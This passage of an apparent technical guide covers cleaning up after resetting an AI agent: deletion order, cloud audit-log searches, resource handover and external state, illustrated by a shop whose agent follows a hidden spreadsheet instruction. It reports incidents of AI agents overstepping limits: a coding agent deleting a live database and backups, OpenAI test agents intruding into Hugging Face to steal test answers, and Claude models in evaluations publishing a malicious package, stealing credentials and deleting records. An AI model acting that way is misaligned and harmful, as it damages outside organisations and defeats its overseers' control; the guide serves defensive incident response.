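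Charges don't always stop either. Google recommends disabling billing before shutting down a project, because some charges may otherwise continue until the end of the billing cycle. Google Cloud's *Shut down and restore a project with Oracle resources* says billing for Oracle databases continues throughout the recovery period unless the customer deletes them first. AWS doesn't automatically cancel subscriptions to other companies' software, and it keeps billing for machines the customer has reserved.

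The table shows what each method would have covered if the shop had used AWS.

| Leftover | Tags | Terraform state file | Broker | Separate account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | If tagged | If the agent used Terraform | If the agent used the broker | Yes |
| Storage bucket | If tagged | If the agent used Terraform | If the agent used the broker | Yes |
| Permanent key | No, the search omits users | If the agent used Terraform | If the agent used the broker | Yes |
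| Webhook at the payment company | No | Only if Terraform also manages that service | Only if the broker also handles that service | No |

A separate account also doesn't cover resources the agent creates in other accounts it can reach. The extra setup is still worthwhile for an agent that reads untrusted text, but a broker with tags as a backup is probably more practical for routine work.

### Which resources to delete first

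The operator should first delete anything that recreates other resources, then delete each remaining resource before the ones it depends on. For example, an Auto Scaling group replaces deleted machines, so the operator has to set the group's size to zero or delete the group first.

Cloud resources can depend on one another in long chains. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) gives an example in which one request to delete an auto-provisioning group involves 12 tools. To create the group, an agent makes a network, a machine, a disk, a snapshot of the disk, an image from the snapshot and a launch template that uses the image. The example is about finding the right tools, but it also suggests deleting these resources in roughly the reverse order. Deleting only the group could leave behind the image, snapshot and disk, which all take up paid storage.

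Switching off the controlling program too early causes a similar problem. Informatica's *Shutting down the Secure Agent machine and cloud resources* concerns ordinary data software, not an AI agent. It tells customers to stop the cluster, then the Secure Agent program, and finally the machine that runs the program. If they shut down that machine first, the cluster's machines stop, but networks, data, logs and storage devices remain. The customer then has to restart the Secure Agent machine to finish the cleanup.

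Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, uses owner references to record which objects own others. When the operator deletes an owner, Kubernetes normally deletes the objects it owns too. Deleting only a container's pod (the unit Kubernetes runs it in) often has no lasting effect, because the pod's owner creates a replacement pod. The operator can also choose to delete only the owner, which leaves the objects it owned running.

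Kubernetes also uses finalizers, which are entries that keep an object in place until a particular clean-up has finished. For example, when an operator deletes the Kubernetes object for a cloud load balancer, which spreads traffic between machines, a controller should delete the load balancer itself and then remove the finalizer. If the operator has already stopped the controller or revoked its cloud access, the object stays in a "Terminating" state. Removing the finalizer by hand makes the object disappear, but the load balancer keeps running and the cluster no longer has a record of it. The operator should therefore revoke the agent's access first and leave the controller's in place until the clean-up has finished. If an attacker may have the controller's credentials, it is safer to revoke those too and delete the load balancer by hand.

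### Deletion protection, backups and delays

Deletion protection prevents a resource from being deleted until someone turns the protection off. After losing the database, Grigorev turned it on in both Terraform and AWS, but notes that a command can still remove it. It prevents accidents well but does little against an agent with permission to change the setting. During a reset, the operator may have to turn it off before deleting resources that the agent protected.

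Disks and backups often outlast the machine that used them. AWS normally deletes a machine's boot disk with the machine but keeps any disk that someone attached later. Snapshots are separate resources, so deleting the machine doesn't remove them. In Kubernetes, a volume with a "Retain" policy leaves its disk behind after the operator deletes the request for storage.

Automatically deleting backups can be worse. In Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, says an agent in Cursor deleted the company's live database and its volume backups with one request. The outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab gives the side of the hosting company, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a long-lived token with access to the whole account on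 the user's computer. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway recovered the data, so at least one copy must have survived.

The agent had used a route that deleted data immediately, while Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) extended that delay to deletions requested through its API. The delay is a good safeguard against mistaken clean-ups, but "deleted" data can still exist two days after a reset.

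The delay can also look like a failed deletion. *Detached volumes can't be deleted* describes how a Railway user, meirelon, moved a database to another region and deleted the old service. The old service's volume remained but no longer appeared on Railway's dashboard, which shows volumes only with the service they belong to. meirelon tried several times to delete the volume, and each time Railway reported success but the volume stayed on the list. Railway then explained that the volume was in its 48-hour retention period, and meirelon accepted that the deletions had worked. A reset script should record such a resource as awaiting deletion and check again when the period ends.

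### Deleting the shop's machine and bucket

Suppose the shop no longer wants the nightly report. An Auto Scaling group keeps the virtual machine running, the agent has attached an extra disk to it, and a program on the machine adds a file to the bucket every minute.

The operator starts with the bucket because it seems simplest. AWS only deletes empty buckets, but the machine adds another file just after the operator empties this one, so the deletion fails. The operator deletes the machine, and the group starts a replacement that also writes to the bucket. On the next attempt, the operator deletes the bucket before a new file arrives. The replacement keeps trying to send reports to the old bucket name. Another AWS customer may be able to claim that name and receive the reports. The operator finally deletes the group, which ends the replacement, but forgets the first machine's extra disk and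 the sales data on it.

A safer order is:

1. Save the IDs of the group, machine, disk and bucket, and copy out any files the shop wants to keep.
2. Take away the permissions of the machine's role, so that programs on it can't write to the bucket or create anything new.
3. Set the group's size to zero, wait for the machine to end, and then delete the group and its launch template.
4. Delete the extra disk and any snapshots of it.
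5. Empty the bucket, including old versions of files if it keeps them, and delete it.
6. List all the resources again, and repeat this after any recovery periods have ended.

If the shop did want the report, the operator would keep the bucket and give it a named owner.

### Expiry dates and the SAM case

The operator can use expiry dates to delete resources that the reset misses. The operator tags each resource with a date and runs a daily program that deletes anything past its date. The agent shouldn't be able to change the date. The program should warn the owner before deleting anything, because it might otherwise delete a bucket containing a report that the shop still uses. A storage service's own expiry rules may not be enough, because they can delete old files without deleting the bucket.

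Such a program has to search for the right resources, which SAM's failed to do. SAM rents cloud machines for its agents and keeps idle ones "warm" for a while so that the next task can start quickly. *The Stopped Node Handoff*, an entry in SAM's journal, describes machines that two clean-up passes both missed. SAM's bot writes the journal from the project's code changes and discussions, so the account is based directly on the project's records but is not independent.

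When a warm machine's time ran out, an alarm changed its status in SAM's database to "stopped" and cleared the record of when it became warm. One clean-up pass looked for running machines that had been warm for too long, so it skipped the stopped machine. The other looked for machines past their maximum lifetime but excluded any with the status "stopped" or "deleted". Both passes therefore missed machines that SAM no longer used but that could still exist at the cloud provider and cost money. The entry describes the bug as expensive but gives no amount.

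SAM added a third pass for these machines. It selects machines marked "stopped" that SAM created automatically for a task, that are older than a set waiting period and that have no active workspaces. It then sends the cloud provider a deletion request for each machine and marks the machine as deleted only if the request succeeds. This is safer for a reset than TanStack's reaper, which discards its record even when the deletion fails. One new test recreates the missed case, and another checks that the pass doesn't delete machines with active workspaces.

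The third pass fixes the known gap, but it still starts from the status in SAM's database, so a later change to those statuses could open another gap. Regularly comparing the database with the cloud provider's own list of machines would catch that gap.

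## Can audit logs show everything an agent created?

Audit logs can't show everything an agent created, but they are the best place to look if no one kept an inventory. An audit log is a record of actions written by the service that carried them out. Its entries can connect a cloud machine, bucket or key to the agent, even if something else the agent left behind created it. The logs are incomplete because services don't record every action by default, and each service records only what happens on its own systems.

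### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

Just before the noon reset, the operator could have asked the agent to list everything it had created. This takes seconds, and the list might include the payment company's webhook, which isn't in the cloud company's log. But the model can only write the list from the text in its context window. If a script creates ten resources and prints "done", that word is the only record of them in the window. The window also doesn't show anything created by a call after it was cancelled. And if the agent created a spare key because of a hidden instruction in the supplier's spreadsheet, the spreadsheet could also have contained an instruction not to mention the key.

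The harness's transcript is more reliable because the harness records each command when the agent runs it. But the transcript contains only the commands and their printed output, which may not show everything the commands changed. On a local computer, the agent may also be able to edit the transcript file.

According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, customers of AWS automatically get an immutable record of the past 90 days of management events, such as creating, changing or deleting a resource, in its audit log, CloudTrail. Even an agent with full control of the account shouldn't be able to delete the record of its key's creation from this history.

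For a longer record, the customer can set up a trail, which copies events to a storage bucket. An agent with enough permission could delete those copies or turn off the trail. According to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, the customer can check whether anyone has changed the files since CloudTrail delivered them, and an organisation can set up a trail that its member accounts can see but can't modify or delete.

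### Searching the log in passes

Each event gives the action, the time, the region and the identity that made the request. Some leftovers have identities of their own, so the operator has to search more than once:

1. List every identity the agent held during the session, including its roles, accounts, keys and tokens.
2. For each identity not yet searched, find every change it made from the start of the session until now.
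3. Ignore requests that failed, and add each new resource to a list of resources.
4. If a change produced a new identity, such as a key, a role session or a machine with its own role, add it to the list of identities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a pass finds no new identity.
6. Remove any resource that the log shows someone has deleted.
7. Compare the remaining resources with what exists in the account now.

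Searching the logs by the agent's identity is better than searching for event names that contain "Create". AWS logs the launch of a virtual machine as "RunInstances", so a search for "Create" would miss it. It would also miss some dangerous changes that don't create anything, such as opening a bucket to the public or letting another account assume a role. For step 6, the operator should search by resource, because a colleague or another program may have deleted something the agent made.

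If a resource on the list doesn't seem to exist during step 7, the operator may be looking in the wrong region. If a resource exists but isn't on the list, it may belong to someone else, or the log may have a gap.

Suppose the shop uses AWS and the operator leaves the virtual machine running until 12:30. The agent made a test bucket before the real one, and the machine runs a backup program.

| Pass | Identity searched | Changes in the log | New identities |
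|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's role, through the 11:40 token | Created a test bucket at 11:44 and deleted it at 11:46; created the permanent key at 11:50; rented the machine at 11:53; created the report bucket at 11:55 | The permanent key and the machine's role |
| 2 | The permanent key | None | None |
| 2 | The machine's role | Made a snapshot of its disk at 12:10; took on a backup role at 12:11 | The backup role's session |
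| 3 | The backup role's session | Copied the snapshot to another region at 12:12 | None |

After removing the test bucket, the operator has five items to check: the key, the machine, the report bucket and the two snapshots. A program left on the machine made both snapshots after the reset, so the old agent couldn't have mentioned them. The operator would also have missed them if they had searched only for the agent's own role.

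Because the machine was still running, it could have created another identity while the operator was searching. The operator should revoke each identity as soon as they find it, unless the shop needs it, and search once more at the end.

The search misses the web server and the 02:00 job, which are on the computer where the agent ran, and the webhook at the payment company. It also can't find a credential that the agent created offline in a format such as Macaroons.

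A search for the agent's identities can also miss machines started by a managed service. AWS starts the machines in an Auto Scaling group using a role that belongs to AWS, so the log contains these events but the search won't return them. The "invokedBy" field marks requests that an AWS service made on a customer's behalf. The operator should search for the group as well as the agent's identities.

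### What the default logs leave out

CloudTrail's default history doesn't include data events, which are actions on the contents of a resource, such as reading or writing a file in a bucket. AWS customers have to turn on logging for these events and may pay extra for it. Without it, that history shows that the shop's agent created a bucket but not what it put there. If the agent saved an instruction in an existing bucket for a later session to load, the history would have no record of it. Turning on this logging after the reset doesn't recover earlier events.

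CloudTrail covers only the services that support it, and customers can choose to record less. AWS's *Logging management events* explains that a trail can omit read events, write events or events from the service that manages encryption keys. Customers can also limit data events to particular actions to save money. An empty search result therefore means little until the operator has checked what the trail was set to record.

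A search of the default history covers one account and one region, and can filter by only one attribute besides time. AWS normally logs the creation of users and permanent keys in its Northern Virginia region. If the shop's machine and bucket are in Ireland, a search there finds both but misses the key. A trail that covers every enabled region avoids this problem if someone set it up before the agent started work.

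Events also take time to reach the logs. CloudTrail publishes a trail's log files about every five minutes, so a search at noon could miss a key created at 11:58. The operator should leave some time between the last revocation and the final pass. Because of the 90-day limit, an operator who resets an agent after four months of work can't use the default history to find what the agent created in the first month.

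Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure have similar logs with different limits.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default log of changes to resources | CloudTrail event history | Admin Activity audit log | Activity log |
| How long it keeps events | 90 days | 400 days | 90 days |
| What customers usually have to turn on | Data events | Data Access audit logs | Resource logs |
| Where a new permanent credential appears | Event history, normally in Northern Virginia | Admin Activity log of the service account's project | Audit log of Microsoft Entra, the identity service |

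Google Cloud keeps logs longer by default, which helps when agents run for months. On Azure, the operator has to search two logs, because a new password for an application's account appears in Entra's log instead of the Activity log. Entra keeps these events for only 7 days on its free plan and 30 days on its paid plans, so the record of a credential can disappear well before the record of the machine that uses it.

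### Which agent made the request?

If three agents use the same permanent key, AWS records that key for all three. The operator can compare the times in the log with each agent's transcript, or look at the network addresses, but agents on the same computer may share an address. Telling agents apart is much easier if each agent session has its own role session. AWS records the name given to a role session when it starts, and for a virtual machine this name is normally the machine's ID. In the shop's case, the operator could use this ID to tell the agent's machine from others with the same role.

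Session names become less useful when one role takes on another, which AWS calls role chaining, because a program can choose a new name for each session. If the agent's first session is "agent-0417" and it starts a second called "nightly", later events carry the name "nightly". The operator can still connect the two because the log entry for the request that started the second session includes the ID of the temporary key that AWS issued. Griggs, in *Keep track of AWS user activity with SourceIdentity attribute*, says that tracking these keys through every change of role was historically the main method. If the second role is in another account, the operator also needs that account's log.

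In April 2021, AWS (2021) introduced a simpler method called source identity, a short piece of text that a program or login service sets when it takes on a role. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, nobody can change this text during the session, and it carries over to any other role the session takes on. If the agent later tries to set a different value, AWS denies the request. The operator can then find the whole chain's actions with one search of the trail for "agent-0417". Alibaba Cloud offers a field with the same name and purpose.

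AWS doesn't check whether the source identity is true. An agent that can choose its own could use a colleague's name or another agent's session number. The controller that issues the agent's token should therefore set the value, and the role's rules should reject any other. Both roles in a chain also need permission to pass the value on, or the second request fails. Requiring a source identity without testing the change first could stop legitimate programs.

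Source identity doesn't solve the shop's hardest cases. The permanent key belongs to a service account, so using it doesn't continue the agent's role session. The virtual machine gets its role from AWS when it starts, which isn't role chaining either. CloudTrail also doesn't record the source identity when an AWS service acts on a person's behalf. Even if the 11:40 token had carried "agent-0417", the events for the two snapshots wouldn't have contained it, so the operator would still have to search in passes.

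On Google Cloud, one service account can impersonate another by requesting a short-lived credential for it. This request is logged only if the customer has turned on Data Access logs for Google Cloud's identity service. The log entries for later actions can include the chain of accounts involved, so the operator may be able to trace a resource back to the agent.

### How far Hugging Face's reconstruction got

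In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Because the agents belonged to another company, Hugging Face had less information than an operator resetting its own agent would normally have.

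*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the report's summary. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from another company's sandbox, which the agents had used as a base. It worked out the shell commands from these logs and compared them with its other main set of records, its own platform's logs, including those from the machines and containers that process datasets. An operator can likewise use an agent's transcript to find out what the agent tried and a cloud audit log to check what happened.

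The check matters because an attempted action may have no effect. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). An employee who worked on the reconstruction told Forlini that every destructive request to the cloud company was a dry run, which tests a request without carrying it out. AWS logs dry runs with an error code, so an operator who ignored that code could look for the effects of actions that never took place.

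Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action. By then, the company had used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 events "in hours" instead of the usual days. Those hours cover only the analysis, and the detailed report appeared on 27 July, two weeks after the attack ended. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in the logs, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. This also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. Operators who plan to analyse logs with a model should test it on this kind of material beforehand.

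Some records were hard to read even after Hugging Face had found them, because the agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a consultancy's summary of the report, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after reproducing the encryption key. An operator who searched for known passwords and keys as plain text could have missed the rest.

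The figure of 17,600 is a minimum because it counts only the actions Hugging Face was "able to recover" from the logs it retrieved, and the team decoded most but not all of the encrypted material. The motive given in the report, that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a test, is an inference. It fits the evidence well, since the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test.

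On 16 July, Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible, and a week later it confirmed that they had broken into four accounts at four outside services. Hugging Face's summary describes the attacker as a single agent, while Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes a swarm of 700. It also reports previously unknown behaviour found in public traces. A victim's logs can therefore show in detail what happened on its own systems without showing how many agents took part or what they did elsewhere.

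The agents' transcripts didn't fill every gap either. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the incident using more than a thousand transcripts, but found that its data didn't capture some of the activity related to the attack. The transcripts were also so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Hugging Face was more certain about some kinds of damage than others. According to noze, it found no unauthorised changes to its code, and its published packages matched the expected versions. This evidence is strong because Hugging Face checked the current state of its systems as well as the logs. Network logs also ruled out bulk copying of an internal database. But Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that finding no bulk copying in the logs doesn't prove that nothing left the company.

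Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. After a compromise, an operator with incomplete logs should likewise replace every credential the agent could have read, even if the logs don't show that the agent used it.

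## Who takes over resources that must keep running?

Deleting everything an agent created can break something people rely on. Suppose the shop's manager plans to use the nightly report to order stock each morning. If the operator deletes the job, the machine and the bucket, the manager gets no figures. If the operator leaves them alone, the old agent's key and saved instruction stay in use.

The operator can avoid both problems with a handover, in which a person takes responsibility for the resource and the operator replaces whatever still connects it to the old agent. If a service must keep running, Lu says a trusted replacement should take over before the agent stops. This order works for a planned reset. After a compromise, revoking access first and accepting an outage is usually safer, because an attacker can use the time the operator spends arranging a handover.

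### Handing over the nightly report

A handover has six steps:

1. Find out who uses the resource, by checking access records, open connections and the settings of other programs, and by asking people.
2. Name a human owner who has agreed to the job and is able to switch the resource off.
3. Review its code and configuration, including saved instructions, startup commands and the addresses it sends data to.
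4. Replace its credentials with new ones that the new owner controls, then revoke the old ones.
5. Remove the agent's permission to use or change the resource.
6. Set a date when the owner has to decide again whether to keep it.

In the shop's case, the first step changes the plan for the web server. The server looked like a leftover, but the webhook sends it sales that the report uses. If the operator had killed the server at noon, the report would still have arrived at 02:00, but without the afternoon's sales.

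The manager agrees to own the report, and a colleague who can read code reviews it and finds the hidden line from the supplier's spreadsheet. Deleting that line might not be enough, because the agent may have followed the spreadsheet in other places too. Rewriting the job as an ordinary script is safer, since adding up sales doesn't require a language model. The 02:00 job then no longer starts an agent, so hidden text has no context window to enter.

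Next, the operator creates a new service account that can only write reports to this bucket, and gives the script short-lived credentials for that account. After a successful test run, the operator deletes the 11:50 key. If an attacker might have that key, the operator should delete it before doing anything else. The rented machine needs a new role, and the webhook needs a new signing secret if it uses one to prove that messages come from the payment company.

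The operator then removes the old agent's role from the bucket's access rules and makes the script read-only for future agent sessions. The manager schedules a review for three months later.

If nobody claims a resource, the operator can switch it off without deleting it and wait for complaints. The wait has to be longer than the gap between uses, so a week is too short for a job that runs once a month.

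### A new owner with the old key

If the operator had changed only the "owner" tag on the bucket and the comment beside the scheduled job, the report would still arrive at 02:00 and the handover would seem to have worked. But anyone with a copy of the old key could still open the bucket, and the job would still follow the old instruction. The manager would be responsible for access that they didn't know about and couldn't control.

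The same thing can happen in Power Automate, Microsoft's service for automating office tasks. Each automated task, or flow, reaches other services through connections that use someone's credentials. If users remove an owner whose credentials a flow uses, Microsoft's *Share a cloud flow* tells them to update those credentials. The remaining owners can use a connection that someone else created, but they can't change its credentials, so they may have to create a new connection.

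Changing the owner of a cloud flow doesn't always remove the old one either. If the flow belongs to a solution, which is a package of related components, the original owner stays on as a co-owner, according to Microsoft's *Change the owner of a cloud flow*. For other flows, the new owner has to make a copy. Copying is less convenient but better for a reset, because a copy sent to another user doesn't include the old connections. Someone still has to switch off the original, or both versions may run.

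Google Cloud ties ownership more closely to credentials. According to its *Scheduling queries*, the owner of a recurring database query is the user whose credentials it runs on. Anyone else who tries to change the query's text or destination may get an error until they take ownership by updating the credentials, which takes 10 to 20 minutes to take effect. This makes it harder to change the listed owner but leave the old credentials in place. But if the query runs on a service account, anyone with access to that account counts as an owner, so an agent with access would remain an owner until the operator removed that access.

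A job that runs on its new owner's personal credentials can fail when that person leaves. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* warns that a flow can fail if its connections belong to a former employee. A service account with a named person responsible for it is therefore better for the nightly report than the manager's own login.

### A worker shared by two agents

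Handover is harder when several agents use the same resource. Suppose agents A and B both authorise a worker, C, and C passes some of its work to another worker, D. D then gets its authority from both A and B, through C.

If the operator withdraws A's authorisation of C, both workers are still authorised through B. Revoking their authority anyway is called over-revocation, and it interrupts legitimate work. If B had never authorised C, both workers should lose their authority. Letting either of them keep it is called under-revocation, which leaves a security hole.

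Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose an exact rule for deciding which agents should lose authority. They represent the agents and their authorisations as a graph, G, with one or more trusted starting points, such as the operator. When someone withdraws an authorisation, e, the agents that lose authority are:

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) means every agent reachable from a starting point by following authorisations, and the backslash means "except". An agent therefore loses its authority only if every route to it used the withdrawn authorisation. In the example, C and D can still be reached through B, so neither loses its authority.

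When an operator resets several agents at once, the program has to remove all the withdrawn authorisations before checking what can still be reached. Suppose C is authorised only by A and B, and both withdraw. A program that checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph will find that C still has the other route, and will leave C running with no valid authority. In tests on random graphs, combining the results of separate checks missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

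Liu and colleagues also ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times in LangGraph, one of the frameworks Khan tested. In 13 combinations, at least one agent got its authority from more than one other agent. The researchers then compared ways of withdrawing an authorisation. In 320 cases where a shared agent still had another source of authority, their rule always kept the agent, while removing everything below the withdrawn authorisation always deleted it. A clean-up limited to one organisation's agents was incomplete in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have reached another organisation.

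The rule's perfect score is expected, since the researchers used the same rule to define the right answer. The simpler methods' failures are more informative, but the researchers chose the workflows, so the counts don't show how often these failures happen in practice. The researchers also examined the code of LangGraph applications written by other people. Of the 18 graphs without loops, 8 had a step that could be reached from more than one other step. This suggests that sharing is fairly common, though the graphs don't record who authorised whom.

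VERA's rule also treats one source of authority as enough, so it would give the wrong answer if A and B both had to approve C's work. Each authorisation carries a digital signature, so another organisation can check the result without contacting a central server. But the check only accounts for withdrawals that organisation has received, and VERA doesn't deliver them.

A worker that should be kept running may still use the wrong authority. C might still have a key it obtained through A, so C has to switch to B's authority alone, as Zhu and Wang require for shared work. If a stock-keeping agent also used the shop's rented machine, the operator would keep the machine but give it a new role with only the permissions the stock-keeping agent's work needs.

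### What happens when the human owner leaves

Recording an owner when creating an agent is easier than finding one during a reset. Surapani and colleagues want the owner recorded before anyone issues the agent's credentials, and also want a record of the agent's business purpose.

Microsoft has built part of this into Entra Agent ID, its identity system for AI agents. Every new agent identity must have at least one sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent's purpose and for deciding whether to keep it. An owner, who manages the agent's settings and credentials, is optional. If someone creates an agent through an application and doesn't name a sponsor, that person normally becomes the sponsor. This puts a name on record, but the person may not realise what they are now responsible for.

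A sponsor can disable or delete an agent, but only an owner or administrator can reverse either action, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks a September change to Microsoft's documentation. This division seems sensible for emergencies, since a manager with no technical training can stop an agent but can't accidentally restore a dangerous one.

According to Microsoft, if the sponsor leaves the company, Entra automatically makes that person's manager the new sponsor. The agent keeps its permissions. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that the manager won't be told unless an administrator has set up notifications. Microsoft also lists the transfer among the tasks that administrators can add to a workflow for departing staff, so they should use a spare account to test whether it happens without that task.

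The sponsor on record can also be out of date. An agent still appears to have a sponsor after an organization disables the sponsor's account, as Semperis, a security company that sells a tool for finding such agents, points out. Checking only that a sponsor is listed will therefore miss some agents that nobody is looking after.

SailPoint lets a company name up to ten additional owners for an agent, who take over if the main owner becomes inactive. This is better than automatically choosing the main owner's manager, provided the additional owners have agreed beforehand and know what the agent does. Okta's *Manage AI agents* also describes giving each agent a human owner. But according to Okta, deactivating an agent in its system doesn't affect the agent's credentials, and deleting it doesn't delete it from the application where it runs.

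All of these systems assign people to agents, but a reset also needs an owner for each resource that must keep running. The sponsor of the shop's agent doesn't automatically become the owner of its bucket, scheduled job or webhook, so the operator has to record an owner for each one separately.

### Should the default be deletion or handover?

If nobody has decided what to do with a leftover process or resource, the operator needs a default. One argument for deleting it is that people rarely come back to clean up. tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a weekly reminder to check a piece of software. Six months later, the user has changed teams and the company no longer uses the software, but the job still runs. Asking for an end date when the task is created wouldn't help much, because people who want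 a weekly task usually expect to keep needing it.

Deletion also doesn't rely on a reviewer noticing every hidden instruction. Mistaken deletions are often easier to spot than forgotten jobs, because someone whose report disappears will probably complain. But if the operator deletes a backup job, people may not find out until they need the backup.

The main argument for handover is that some losses can't be repaired. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal for governing agents, would narrow an agent's authority instead of ending it if a full stop would cause significant loss. The parties would agree on notice periods in advance. Another argument is that operators often don't know which tasks depend on which resources. Lu notes that when records are incomplete, a shutdown can interrupt unrelated tasks. Microsoft also warns that disabling every agent identity in an organisation may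 push teams towards other kinds of account that are harder to monitor.

Deleting resources is the better default after a compromise, in test environments, and for anything that is easy to rebuild. Handing them over makes more sense after a routine reset if the agent has worked for months, other people use what it made, or the records are poor. The choice also depends on what is left behind, because stored data that nobody can reach is much less dangerous than a working key.

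| Leftover with no confirmed owner | Sensible default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Revoke it at the reset | A new owner can get a new one |
| Program or scheduled job | Stop it, keep a copy and wait before deleting it | It can't act while stopped, and someone may claim it |
| Stored data | Block access and keep it for a fixed period | Nobody may be able to recreate it |
| Resource that another agent uses | Keep it, using only the other agent's authority | Deleting it would interrupt authorised work |

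These defaults need a deadline, or the waiting period could last indefinitely. Entra can enforce a similar deadline on an agent's permissions. When access is about to expire, the system notifies the sponsor, who can let it end or request an extension, which needs fresh approval. The same rule could apply to leftover resources, so that each is kept past its expiry date only if its owner decides to keep it.

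## What can an operator not undo?

The shop can hand over or delete its bucket, because the bucket is in the shop's own cloud account. The webhook is a setting on the payment company's systems, which makes it external state, meaning an effect that the operator can't delete alone because it is on a system the operator doesn't control. Even if the operator logs in and clicks "delete", the payment company's software has to delete the webhook.

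The operator can delete some external state directly, through a login they have kept. For other state, they may have to ask the other party to delete it, or they may only be able to stop its future effects. There are also some effects the operator can neither undo nor stop.

| What the agent did | What the operator can usually still do | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an account at an outside service | Delete it with a retained login, or ask the service to close it | The service's own records, and anything other users copied |
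| Registered a webhook | Delete it with a retained login, or ask the service to | Data the webhook has already sent |
| Published a software package | Remove it with a retained login, or ask the registry to | Copies on computers that downloaded it |
| Copied data to someone else's system | Ask the holder to delete it, and replace any passwords or keys in it | Copies that the holder missed or kept |
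| Made a payment | Cancel it before it goes through, or ask for a refund later | The record of the payment, and often a fee |
| Handed work to another company's agent | Ask the other agent to cancel the remaining work | Whatever that agent has already done |
| Sent an email | Nothing, apart from sending a correction | The message, and anything the reader did because of it |

Work handed to another company's agent is especially hard to trace, because that agent may have ordered stock or opened accounts in its own company's name. The operator has to ask the other company what its agent did, quoting the task number if the harness kept it.

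### Deleting the webhook before losing the login

Suppose the shop no longer wants the nightly report, and the agent registered the webhook with a key to the shop's payment account. A webhook usually belongs to the account, not the key that created it, so revoking the key doesn't stop the webhook from sending sales data. But the shop's owner has a separate login, so they can revoke the agent's key straight away and then delete the webhook themselves.

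Cleanup is harder if the agent opened its own account with the payment company, used the shop's login to give that account access to the sales, and registered the webhook there. Suppose the password is in a file in the sandbox, and the payment company sends password resets to a mailbox that the agent created. If the operator destroys the sandbox and closes the mailbox, they lock themselves out of the account while the webhook keeps working. The shop can revoke the account's access, which should stop new sales from reaching the webhook. But the account stays open with the old sales in it, and the operator, who can't sign in, has to persuade the payment company to close it.

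Stopping the web server doesn't remove the webhook. Payment companies commonly retry failed deliveries, and if the server's internet address later passes to someone else, that person could receive notifications of the shop's sales.

The operator can avoid the lockout by taking over the login before closing anything:

1. Copy the account's name and password and the webhook's ID from the sandbox.
2. Take over the mailbox, change both passwords, sign out all other sessions and replace the agent's keys.
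3. Delete the webhook and list the account's webhooks again, although some services give no evidence that one has closed.
4. Save any records the shop needs, then close the account.
5. Close the mailbox and destroy the sandbox.

Changing the passwords and keys locks out the agent while the operator keeps access. If the operator can't take over the account quickly after a compromise, revoking access still comes first, and the payment company then has to handle whatever remains.

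### A package that ran on 15 systems

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. The tests were security exercises with invented targets. Anthropic wrote in its instructions that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, had left the connection open.

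In one incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 opened an email account and an account at PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and published a malicious package there. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

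PyPI removed the package before Anthropic knew there was a problem. The removal stopped new downloads but didn't affect the 15 systems that had already run the package. The stolen credentials would keep working until the security company replaced them. Anthropic didn't report in its July post whether anyone closed the email and PyPI accounts. The run ended when its session timed out, which had no effect on the systems, credentials or accounts.

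Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and identified the three incidents on Friday. On Monday it contacted Irregular and the three organisations. It also told PyPI about the package and sent information to help identify it. When Anthropic published its post on 30 July, it had reached two of the organisations and was still trying to reach the third. Neither of the two had noticed the intrusion.

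By September, Anthropic had notified everyone affected. It also believed that all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them. If so, lasting damage is less likely, but one of those systems had leaked the credentials that let the model into a live database.

Anthropic's account of the other incidents also changed. In July, it said Claude Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials from one organisation and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic couldn't restore those records itself, because that would take a backup held by the organisation. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first review missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

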